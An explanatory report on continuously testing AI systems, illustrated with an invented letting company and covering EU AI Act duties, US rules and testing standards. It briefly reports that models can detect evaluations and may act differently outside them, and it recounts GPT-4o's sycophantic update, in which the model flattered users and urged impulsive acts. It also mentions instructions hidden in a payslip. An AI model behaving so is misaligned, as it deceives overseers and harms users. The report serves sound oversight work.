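# Continuous testing of AI systems for accuracy, privacy, security, bias, safety and competition-law risk

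## What continuous testing is and why one test before release is not enough

Continuous testing of an AI system means testing it before release and repeatedly while it is in use, against limits the organisation has set in advance. Testers look for six kinds of failure: wrong results, leaks of personal data, vulnerability to attack, unequal treatment of groups, physical or other serious harm, and breaches of competition law. Testing before launch is now common. Testing after launch is harder, but it is needed because a good result only shows how the system performed on one day, with the inputs the testers happened to choose.

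A continuous testing programme consists of testing, monitoring and audits. *Testing* means giving a system chosen inputs, or checking a sample of its real outputs, and scoring the results against a stated *measure*, a number such as an error rate. *Monitoring* means collecting signals from a system in use, such as logs, complaints and outcomes, whether or not anyone has designed a test. In an *audit*, someone who did not build and does not run the system reviews whether testing and controls meet stated criteria. Other writers define these terms differently. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, counts any measurement after release as monitoring, including tests. The DRCF, a forum of four UK digital regulators, uses "algorithmic auditing" for anything from checking governance documents to testing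 an algorithm's outputs. A buyer whose supplier promises to "audit" its model should ask which of these activities the supplier means.

To decide whether a test result requires action, the organisation compares it with an *acceptable limit*. This is the value of the measure, set before the test, beyond which the organisation has said it must act. The *gap* is the difference between the result and the limit, stated with its uncertainty.

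The letting example, in which the company and all the numbers are invented, illustrates these terms. A letting company finds tenants for landlords and manages their properties. Each month its AI system scores 2,000 tenancy applications and answers 50,000 messages from tenants. It also recommends rents. If staff feed the system 500 old messages and mark its answers, they are testing it. If they count the tenants who write back to complain, they are monitoring it. If an outsider checks whether the 500 messages were a fair sample and whether anyone did anything about the wrong answers, the outsider is auditing it.

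### What "continuous" means in practice

Some advisers take "continuous" literally. In AI or Not's *Dominique Shelton-Leipzig and Pamela Isom*, a podcast interview, the US privacy lawyer Dominique Shelton Leipzig says that weekly or quarterly tests are not enough and that companies should check output "every second of every minute of every day".

Some checks can run on every output. In the letting example, software can scan each outgoing reply for abuse or another tenant's phone number and hold back any that contain either. Other measures need more than a single output. A ratio of approval rates between two groups of applicants is meaningful only once there are enough decisions to compare, and nobody knows whether the system was right to call an applicant reliable until some months of rent have been due. Checks that need a person to read and mark answers also cost too much to run on all 50,000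 messages. Checks that can't run on every output should run on a schedule, but Rao and colleagues list the best interval among the field's open questions.

AI systems should also be tested outside the schedule when something changes. Wingate (2024), in a magazine article for company directors, reports Shelton Leipzig's advice to verify accuracy even after routine changes, such as a new version of the operating system. The Council on Criminal Justice (2026), a US policy organisation, gives a longer list of reasons to reassess a system, such as new uses, new populations, signs of degraded performance, evidence of bias and changes in the law. Several of these can occur without any change to the software. For example, if the letting company starts to take student tenants, whose incomes and credit histories differ from those of its earlier applicants, it should test the scoring again.

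### Why a pass before release expires

A single test before release can miss faults that are already present. Generative models typically give different outputs for the same input, so even a careful test only samples what the system might do. Suppose that in the letting example one reply in 1,000 invents a legal right that the tenant does not have. A test of 500 messages will miss the fault about 61% of the time (0.999 to the power of 500). In use, at 50,000 messages a month, the same fault will reach about 50 tenants a month. Rao and colleagues also note that researchers have found models that can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside it.

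One test before release is also not enough because of *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, the model or the world that makes earlier test results a poor guide. Inputs change when people ask about different things. If the letting company tested its system in summer, on questions about keys and deposits, the first cold week will bring messages about broken boilers and carbon monoxide alarms that the test did not cover.

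Suppliers change the model itself, so a company that rents its model can have a different system from one week to the next without changing its own software. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor a new feature before it went live.

A security test before release mostly covers attacks the testers already know. Once the system is live, anyone with access can keep trying new attacks and learn from the results. Each tool or data source the company later connects gives attackers another way to attack the system.

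Finally, the standard for testing a system can change even when the system doesn't. On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the guidance on testing financial models that two of them had issued in 2011. Banks that had based their checks on the old guidance had to review those checks.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces it, although a system that searches the web or a company database will answer differently as the contents change. In getAbstract's interview *Deploying AI without Knowing What the Output Is Doing in Real-Time*, Shelton Leipzig gives a different explanation of drift. She says that all generative models drift because data on the internet continually influences them, which is misleading about the mechanism. Understanding the mechanism helps testers decide what to record: model versions, standing instructions, connected data and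 the mix of incoming questions.

Her main example is a parcel company's chatbot that worked well for eight months and then, in January 2024, swore at a customer and criticised the company. She presents this as drift, but her account doesn't rule out a software change or a customer who provoked it. It is clearer that monitoring failed, because the customer sent a recording to the email address beside the chatbot and nobody read it for 48 hours. The customer then posted the recording on X, where it drew more than 2.2 million views.

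### An update that passed its tests

A better-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, usage and feedback had made the fault clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours.

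The update had generally done well on OpenAI's prepared test sets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but caused the problem together. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

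Running the same tests every hour would not have caught the fault, because the model would have passed each time. Staff found it through two days of monitoring and only then began adding a test for it. This is the main reason continuous testing needs somebody to read complaints and turn them into new tests, rather than only rerunning a fixed set on a schedule. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, so organisations that relied on ChatGPT that weekend had no notice that they needed to retest. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made sycophantic answers more dangerous.

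### Six areas, and why one team rarely covers them

The letting company would need to ask at least one question in each area. The failures in the table are invented, like the company.

| Area | Question | A failure in the letting example | Who would recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the system wrong? | A reliable applicant gets a low score | Letting staff, data scientists |
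| Privacy | Does it use or reveal personal data that it should not? | A reply to one tenant mentions another's rent arrears | Data protection staff |
| Security | Can an attacker take control of it or get data out of it? | An applicant hides instructions to the system in a payslip | Security engineers |
| Bias | Do groups of people get worse results without good reason? | Equally reliable applicants from one ethnic group get lower scores | Statisticians, discrimination lawyers |
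| Safety | Can its output lead to injury or other serious harm? | A tenant who smells gas gets advice to wait until Monday | Gas and building safety staff |
| Competition law | Does it help competitors to align prices, or restrict competition in some other way? | Rent recommendations draw on rival firms' confidential rents | Competition lawyers, economists |

Each function raises more than one kind of risk. Scoring can be inaccurate or biased, and because it uses payslips and bank statements, it also raises privacy concerns and is a target for attackers. The message service can leak data or endanger someone, and it may serve tenants who write in poor English worse than others. Rent recommendations can be inaccurate, and they may also raise competition-law concerns, depending on where the data came from.

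The last column shows why one team seldom manages all of this. An engineer can build a test that sends the system 200 messages about gas, but a person who knows gas safety has to say which replies are dangerous. Shelton Leipzig also says in the getAbstract interview that the experts who already know a company's standards must supply them for each area. The UK government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* divides the work among data scientists, developers, test engineers and policy staff.

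Splitting the work by specialism creates problems because measures in one area can interfere with another. Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, argues that the risks are connected and need coordinated controls rather than isolated safeguards. In the letting example, a test for ethnic bias needs information about applicants' ethnicity, which the privacy team would rather not hold. A filter that removes phone numbers from replies prevents leaks but also removes the emergency number from the answer about gas. Someone with authority over all six areas has to settle such conflicts.

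### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "continuous testing" has an older and narrower meaning in software engineering. Saff (2004), in *Automatic continuous testing to speed software development*, used it for a tool that saves time by running regression tests in the background while a programmer edits code. These tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Saff and Ernst (2003), in *Reducing wasted development time via continuous testing*, estimated that programmers lost 10–15% of their development time to stopping for tests and finding errors late. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 the industry was settling on DevOps, which joins development to operation and automates checks across both. MLOps later did much the same for machine learning. Rao and colleagues caution that these tools supply only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

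Software developers broadly assume that a program breaks when somebody edits it. Banks have had to deal with models that go wrong without being edited, because borrowers or the economy have changed. According to Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, the 2011 US guidance had three core elements of model validation: conceptual soundness (whether the model makes sense), ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis (comparing the model's predictions with what happened).

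The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that text. It also covers "effective challenge", the Federal Reserve's term for critical analysis by objective experts, from a model's development through to its monitoring in use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. If the letting company were a bank, the guidance would probably cover its applicant scoring, but it would not cover a message service built on a generative model.

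The same ideas appear in advice to company boards about AI in general. In *A framework for assessing AI risk*, Stackpole reports that Shelton Leipzig, drawing on the EU's AI Act and a White House blueprint, called for continuous testing before and after deployment. She later arranged her advice under the acronym TRUST. Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate* lists its five parts: triage of uses by risk, the right data and the rights to it, "uninterrupted testing, monitoring, and auditing", supervision by humans, and technical documentation. In her slides, *TRUSTworthy AI*, Shelton Leipzig shortens the third part to "uninterrupted monitoring".

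The six areas are similar to Wingate's list but not identical. Her article has seven: algorithmic impact, intellectual property, accuracy, product safety, privacy, cybersecurity and antitrust, the American term for competition law. The TRUST programme's course handbook, *Facilitator Guide* (2025), and the getAbstract interview also list seven, with bias in place of algorithmic impact, though the interview includes antitrust only "if applicable". Removing intellectual property would leave the six areas, but none of these versions does so, so the six-area list cannot be credited to TRUST. A company that generates text or images for sale would have good reason to add intellectual property back.

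Board advice of this kind gives directors questions to ask but does not specify how many outputs to check, what result is bad enough to matter or who must then do what. An organisation has to settle those points as part of a cycle in which it sets limits, tests the system repeatedly, reports the results, acts on failures and retests. In the letting example, the company might decide that no more than 2% of answers about deposits may be wrong. The system passes before release, and staff repeat the test every month and after every update. After one update, 5% of the answers are wrong, on a sample large enough to rule out chance. Staff report this to the manager responsible, who sends deposit questions to human staff while the supplier works on a fix. The system answers those questions again once it has passed the retest.

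## Laws that require repeated testing

Few laws require an organisation to run that whole cycle, and many that apply to AI do not mention testing. Some require testing or monitoring, so a regulator can act against an organisation that neglects it even if nobody has been harmed. Others prohibit a result, such as discrimination, and leave organisations to work out how to avoid it. Competition law, including recent laws on pricing software, mostly works this way. Failing to test does not itself break these laws, but if the prohibited result occurs, an organisation that never tested will struggle to show that it took care.

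Anyone planning a testing programme needs to look for both testing duties and potential liability, because liability can apply to systems that no testing duty covers. A testing duty usually comes with a date and a list of records to keep.

### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives most testing duties to the *provider*, the party that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer*, the party that uses the system under its authority, has lighter duties. If the company in the invented letting example bought its scoring system from a software firm, the software firm would be the provider and the letting company the deployer. The letting company would become the provider if it put its own name on the system.

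Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, such as employment, education, law enforcement and credit. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Annex III does not name tenant selection, but it includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent may well count. The letting company should ask a lawyer before assuming either way. Annex III does not list answering tenants' messages or recommending rents.

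### What providers must test

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks discovered once the system is in use, and take measures against them. The *residual risk*, which remains after these measures, must be acceptable, but the Act does not define an acceptable level.

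Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric could be the share of reliable applicants who get a low score. The article does not define "probabilistic thresholds", but the term most naturally means acceptable limits stated as rates or probabilities, since no provider can promise that a system will never fail.

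In the letting example, the software firm might decide in advance that at most 8% of reliable applicants may get a low score. It then runs the system on the old applications of 1,000 tenants who paid on time, and 60 of them get a low score. The error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.7% to 7.6%. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.) The whole interval lies below 8%, so the system passes. If the firm had chosen the 8% limit after seeing the result, it would not have met the requirement.

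Article 9 requires testing only up to release. The case for repeating the tests afterward rests mainly on three other articles. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity includes resistance to attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The article doesn't mention later tests, but it implies them, because a provider can't tell from a launch test whether a system will still be accurate three years later.

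Article 15 also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Customers can then compare the stated accuracy with their own results. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. If the letting company's system learned only from the applicants it had accepted, it would have no data to correct its mistakes about those it had rejected.

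The clearest requirement to repeat tests is in *Article 17* of the EU AI Act, on quality management. The provider must write down its test procedures for before, during and after development, and "the frequency with which they have to be carried out". The Act sets no frequency, so the provider must choose one and be ready to defend it. The European standard EN 18286 covers these quality management systems. Small providers may use simpler quality management, but it must still be rigorous enough to ensure that the AI complies.

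The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively collect and analyse performance data after release, throughout the system's lifetime, to check that it still complies. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish a template for one by 2 September 2027. Monitoring can use data from deployers, so the software firm in the letting example would need an arrangement to learn which accepted tenants later fell into arrears.

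For most stand-alone systems, nobody outside the company has to approve the test results before release. According to the recitals to the 2026 amendments, outside bodies currently assess compliance for only one Annex III category, biometric systems. In the other categories, providers assess their own compliance, and a buyer who wants an independent assessment has to ask for one.

When a business turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the system's provider. The amended Article 25 then requires the original provider to explain known failure modes and give the business technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a company planning such a change should read the original provider's terms first.

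### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions. They must appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

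None of this obliges a deployer to run tests, but monitoring can miss faults that nobody complains about. If the letting company turns down a reliable applicant because of a low score, the applicant will probably never learn that the score was wrong. To catch such errors, the company can check a sample of scores itself and compare the error rate with the one in the instructions.

Deployers must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the letting company starts taking student tenants, it should ask whether the supplier has tested the system on students.

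### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for showing compliance were late. AI in machinery will follow separate rules under machinery law, which are also due by 2 August 2028.

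The regulation did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter of the Act. This should make little difference in practice, because the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until the new dates.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If the first sale of a type and model came before the relevant date, that system is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the software firm in the letting example sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 9. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A buyer should ask when the supplier first sold the system and what has changed since. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, so a supplier that relies on the exemption should record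 every update.

The regulation also now allows deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, subject to safeguards. This removes one reason for not looking for bias, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that it creates no obligation to look.

### A ban that is hard to meet without testing

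The same European Union regulation adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on certain AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

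The ban covers "nudifier" apps, which exist to make such images. It also covers general-purpose image tools if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or capabilities, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct observed or reported misuse. For deployers, the ban applies only to those who use a system for the purpose of making such material.

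Suppose the letting company, under its own name, offers landlords a tool that uses a general image model to add furniture to photographs of empty rooms. If a landlord could upload a photograph of a tenant and get back a realistic nude image, the company might be in breach even though it never intended that use.

Providers probably cannot show compliance without testing for this, although the regulation does not order them to test. Because generative models vary in their output, a provider has to try repeatedly to produce an output to find out whether it is reproducible. Under the regulation's recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A written policy against these images does not, on its own, demonstrate anything about their likelihood.

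The results of one round of tests will eventually be out of date. Under the recital, safeguards should take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them, and both those attempts and the state of the art change. A provider that corrects a reported misuse also needs to test again to find out whether the correction worked.

A test can also miss a rare fault. If 1 in 333 attempts triggers the fault, a test of 1,000 attempts will miss it about 5% of the time. Testers should take legal advice before they start, because producing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even in a test.

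### United States: agencies, a pharmacy chain and banks

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The most direct federal duty to test applies to the government itself, under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI. According to ML Strategies, a government-relations firm, this includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions on access to housing or credit. If a federal agency used the letting company's scoring to decide who gets housing, the agency would have to test it.

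Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven minimum practices in the memorandum, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring. Pre-deployment tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies also need a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies had 365 days to document compliance, so the deadline passed in April 2026. Agencies can grant waivers but must report them to OMB and disclose them publicly.

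Private companies face a more general rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair practices and does not mention AI or testing. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, used Section 5 in December 2023 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Rite Aid's facial recognition system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC argued that the company had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, such as testing the system's accuracy before use and tracking false matches afterwards. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the company had allegedly not assessed whether the technology would harm people disproportionately because of race or gender.

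Under its settlement with the FTC, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years (*In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*). Before it uses any other automated biometric surveillance, it must set up a monitoring programme that identifies and addresses risks of physical, financial or reputational harm, HIPAA Journal reports. If it can't control the risks, it must stop using the system. The FTC also requires the company to investigate complaints and answer them in writing, obtain independent assessments of its information security, and send the agency a yearly certification from its chief executive.

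The order binds only Rite Aid, but it is useful to other companies as a record of what a regulator thought a reasonable programme should contain. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes a description of the order as "a baseline" for a comprehensive algorithmic fairness programme. A company outside biometrics could reasonably borrow its structure, especially the requirements to investigate complaints and to stop when the risks are out of control. It should not treat the order as a safe harbour, since the FTC has not promised to refrain from acting against companies that follow it.

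Bank supervisors now ask for less repeated testing than they did in 2011. Under that year's guidance, SR 11-7, they told banks to review each model at least once a year. Its replacement, SR 26-2, sets no interval and lets the timing vary with the model's purpose and how often it changes. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

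SR 26-2 is a good description of how to test models repeatedly. Under this guidance, banks generally validate a model before first use, and consider adjusting or rebuilding it when its results stay outside the bank's own limits. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. A letting company that buys its scoring system could use the guidance to decide what to check, although the guidance does not apply to it.

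### State laws: Colorado steps back, Illinois adds audits

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the broadest state law of this kind. It would have required reasonable care, risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

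Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual assessments but keeps duties to disclose and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, which compares the two laws, lists the new law's governance duties as "None". New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, so it now goes further on testing than Colorado.

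Companies in Colorado still have a reason to test. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other by contract. Goodwin expects businesses to use governance frameworks and standards to show reasonable care. Shook, Hardy & Bacon adds that the new law divides liability by each party's share of the blame, known as comparative fault. A deployer that had tested for bias and acted on the results would have much more evidence to offer about its share than one that had relied on the supplier's assurances.

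California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply only to developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They choose the tests, but they break the law if they don't follow the framework they published.

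New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. California and New York both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under the California and New York laws, outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers publish about themselves.

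The letting company is far too small for any of these three laws, though they may apply to the developer of the model behind its message service. Even then, the company would have little assurance about its own system, because a framework for catastrophic risk does not cover whether the service gives tenants correct advice about deposits or keeps their arrears private.

### Who must do what, and from when

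| Rule | Who | What | From | Duty to test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers | Test before release against preset limits, schedule later tests, monitor in use | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Providers | The same | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor, keep logs, stop use if there is a risk | The same two dates | Monitoring only |
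| EU ban on non-consensual intimate images | Mainly providers | Prevent the output reliably | 2 December 2026 | No, but hard to meet without tests |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Test high-impact AI before use, then monitor | Documented by April 2026 | Yes |
| Rite Aid order | Rite Aid only | Run a monitoring programme before using biometric surveillance | Proposed December 2023 | Monitoring and risk control |
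| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks above $30 billion | Validate and monitor models, except generative and agentic AI | 17 April 2026 | No, guidance only |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Disclose and keep records | 1 January 2027, unless delayed | No |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a risk framework | January 2026 | Yes, as the developer's framework provides |
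| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | 1 January 2027 | Depends on the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 | Audit |

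## What standards say about how to test

The AI Act requires providers to write down their test procedures but does not describe any. Organisations turn to technical standards and government frameworks for the detail. These are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. They give extensive guidance on how to plan, record and review tests, but rarely specify how good a result has to be.

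### Management systems, test methods and harmonised standards

A *management-system standard*, such as the international AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work, including who is responsible, what staff must record and how managers review the work. An outside body can audit and certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001.

A *test-method standard* describes how to design, run and record tests. In the letting example, a management-system standard would require the company to decide who checks the answers about deposits and when, while a test-method standard would help those people choose which questions to ask the system.

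A *harmonised standard* is a European standard requested by the European Commission. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Providers may use other methods, but then they have to show compliance without the presumption.

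EN 18286, on quality management for AI, is a harmonised management-system standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is not harmonised, so a certificate for it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 checks the management system

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers monitoring, internal audit and management review. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure and when to analyse the results. It must keep records as evidence.

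Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether staff follow it in practice. The auditors must be impartial, so the person who runs the monthly tests should not audit them. Top management must then review the system at planned intervals, using the monitoring and audit results and any trend in failures, and record what it decides to change. Under clause 10, the organisation must correct each failure, look for its cause and check that the correction worked.

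An annex lists controls for AI systems, including verification and validation before release and monitoring during operation. An organisation must justify leaving out any control.

If the letting company adopted the standard, it might write down that staff mark 500 answers a month, that someone from the finance team audits the marking twice a year, and that the directors see the results every quarter. The company would have to choose those numbers itself.

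### From a risk to a test record

The most detailed international guidance on testing AI is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025). It applies an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Its method is risk-based, meaning that testers start with what could go wrong and choose their tests accordingly. The steps below follow its order, using an invented risk from the letting example.

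1. Identify the risk. A tenant who smells gas might get advice to wait until Monday. The team estimates how likely this is and how serious it would be, which determines how much testing it deserves.
2. Choose the test level. Testers can examine one component, such as the model, or the whole system. Here they need the whole system, because a filter might remove the emergency number from an answer that the model got right.
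3. Choose the test type. Besides the common types used for all software, the specification has specialist types for data quality and for AI models. For gas, the team needs a functional test of whether the reply tells the tenant to leave and call the emergency line.
4. Choose a technique for designing the test cases. In equivalence partitioning, testers divide inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and test some from each. The groups might be a smell of gas, a hissing pipe and a carbon monoxide alarm. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, for example by misspelling "smell".
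5. Decide how to measure coverage. One measure is the share of groups that have at least one test.
6. Run the tests and record them. The 29119 series has templates for a test plan, test cases, a log of what happened, an incident report for each failure and a completion report.

Full coverage does not establish a low failure rate. The letting company could cover every group with one message from each. But a generative model's answers vary, so the company would need to send many messages from each group, and repeat them, to estimate how often the system fails.

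Other parts of the series are at earlier stages of development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Part 3, on verification and validation, as a draft. Part 3 will cover formal methods (mathematical proof that a system has a property), simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* covers red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. ISO and IEC registered it as a new project in April 2025. Part 8, on generative systems that answer text with text, would be the most relevant to the letting company's message service.

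### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard is for providers, so in the letting example it would apply to the software firm that sells the scoring system.

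The public draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), requires test plans to suit the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, and describe the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce the test. Providers should check the final text for changes.

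The draft requires both verification and validation. Verification confirms, with evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation confirms that those requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. Suppose the software firm requires its system to predict missed credit-card payments. Tests might verify that it does so accurately, but the system would fail validation if missed card payments did not reliably predict missed rent.

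Providers must complete validation before releasing a system or any change to it, even a change too small to count as a substantial modification. They must also validate after development, at a frequency they choose, and reassess the risks based on the results.

After sale, providers must gather information from logs, deployers, complaints and authorities, and track whether their measures against risk are working. If a provider needs the deployer's help to monitor a system, the provider's instructions must include any monitoring requirements needed to reduce risk. In the letting example, these could include reporting tenants' arrears.

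The provider must also define in advance what counts as a breach. Under the draft, a breach can be a single event, several events within a period, a gradual shift or a result outside a tolerance. In the letting example, one reply that reveals another tenant's arrears could be a breach, while wrong answers about deposits might count as one only if they exceed 2% in a month.

EN 18286 mainly changes testing by giving providers a recognised way to organise and document their choice of limits, sample sizes and intervals. Providers still make those choices themselves, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" overstates its effect on testing.

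The legal benefit is also limited. In its request for the standards, the European Commission says the presumption of conformity applies to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which deal with the system itself. EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, on quality management, so a provider should take legal advice on how far the presumption helps and should not assume that good quality management creates a presumption that its system is accurate or secure.

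### Companion standards still in draft

Providers need other standards for accuracy, security and bias, and most of these are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the following as under development in July 2026.

| Subject | Draft | Possible use in the letting example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Deciding which risks are acceptable |
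| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Recording which model version scored an applicant |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Explaining the system's limits to the letting company |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Letting staff overrule a score |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Resisting instructions hidden in a payslip |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Comparing scores between ethnic groups |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Checking whether old applications represent current ones |
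| Accuracy of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | Marking answers to tenants |

Until the Commission harmonises a standard for a requirement, a provider has to show compliance another way. The draft text in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the options: harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or the provider's own technical solution. A provider can start with the draft standards but should expect to revise its tests when the final versions appear.

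### The NIST framework

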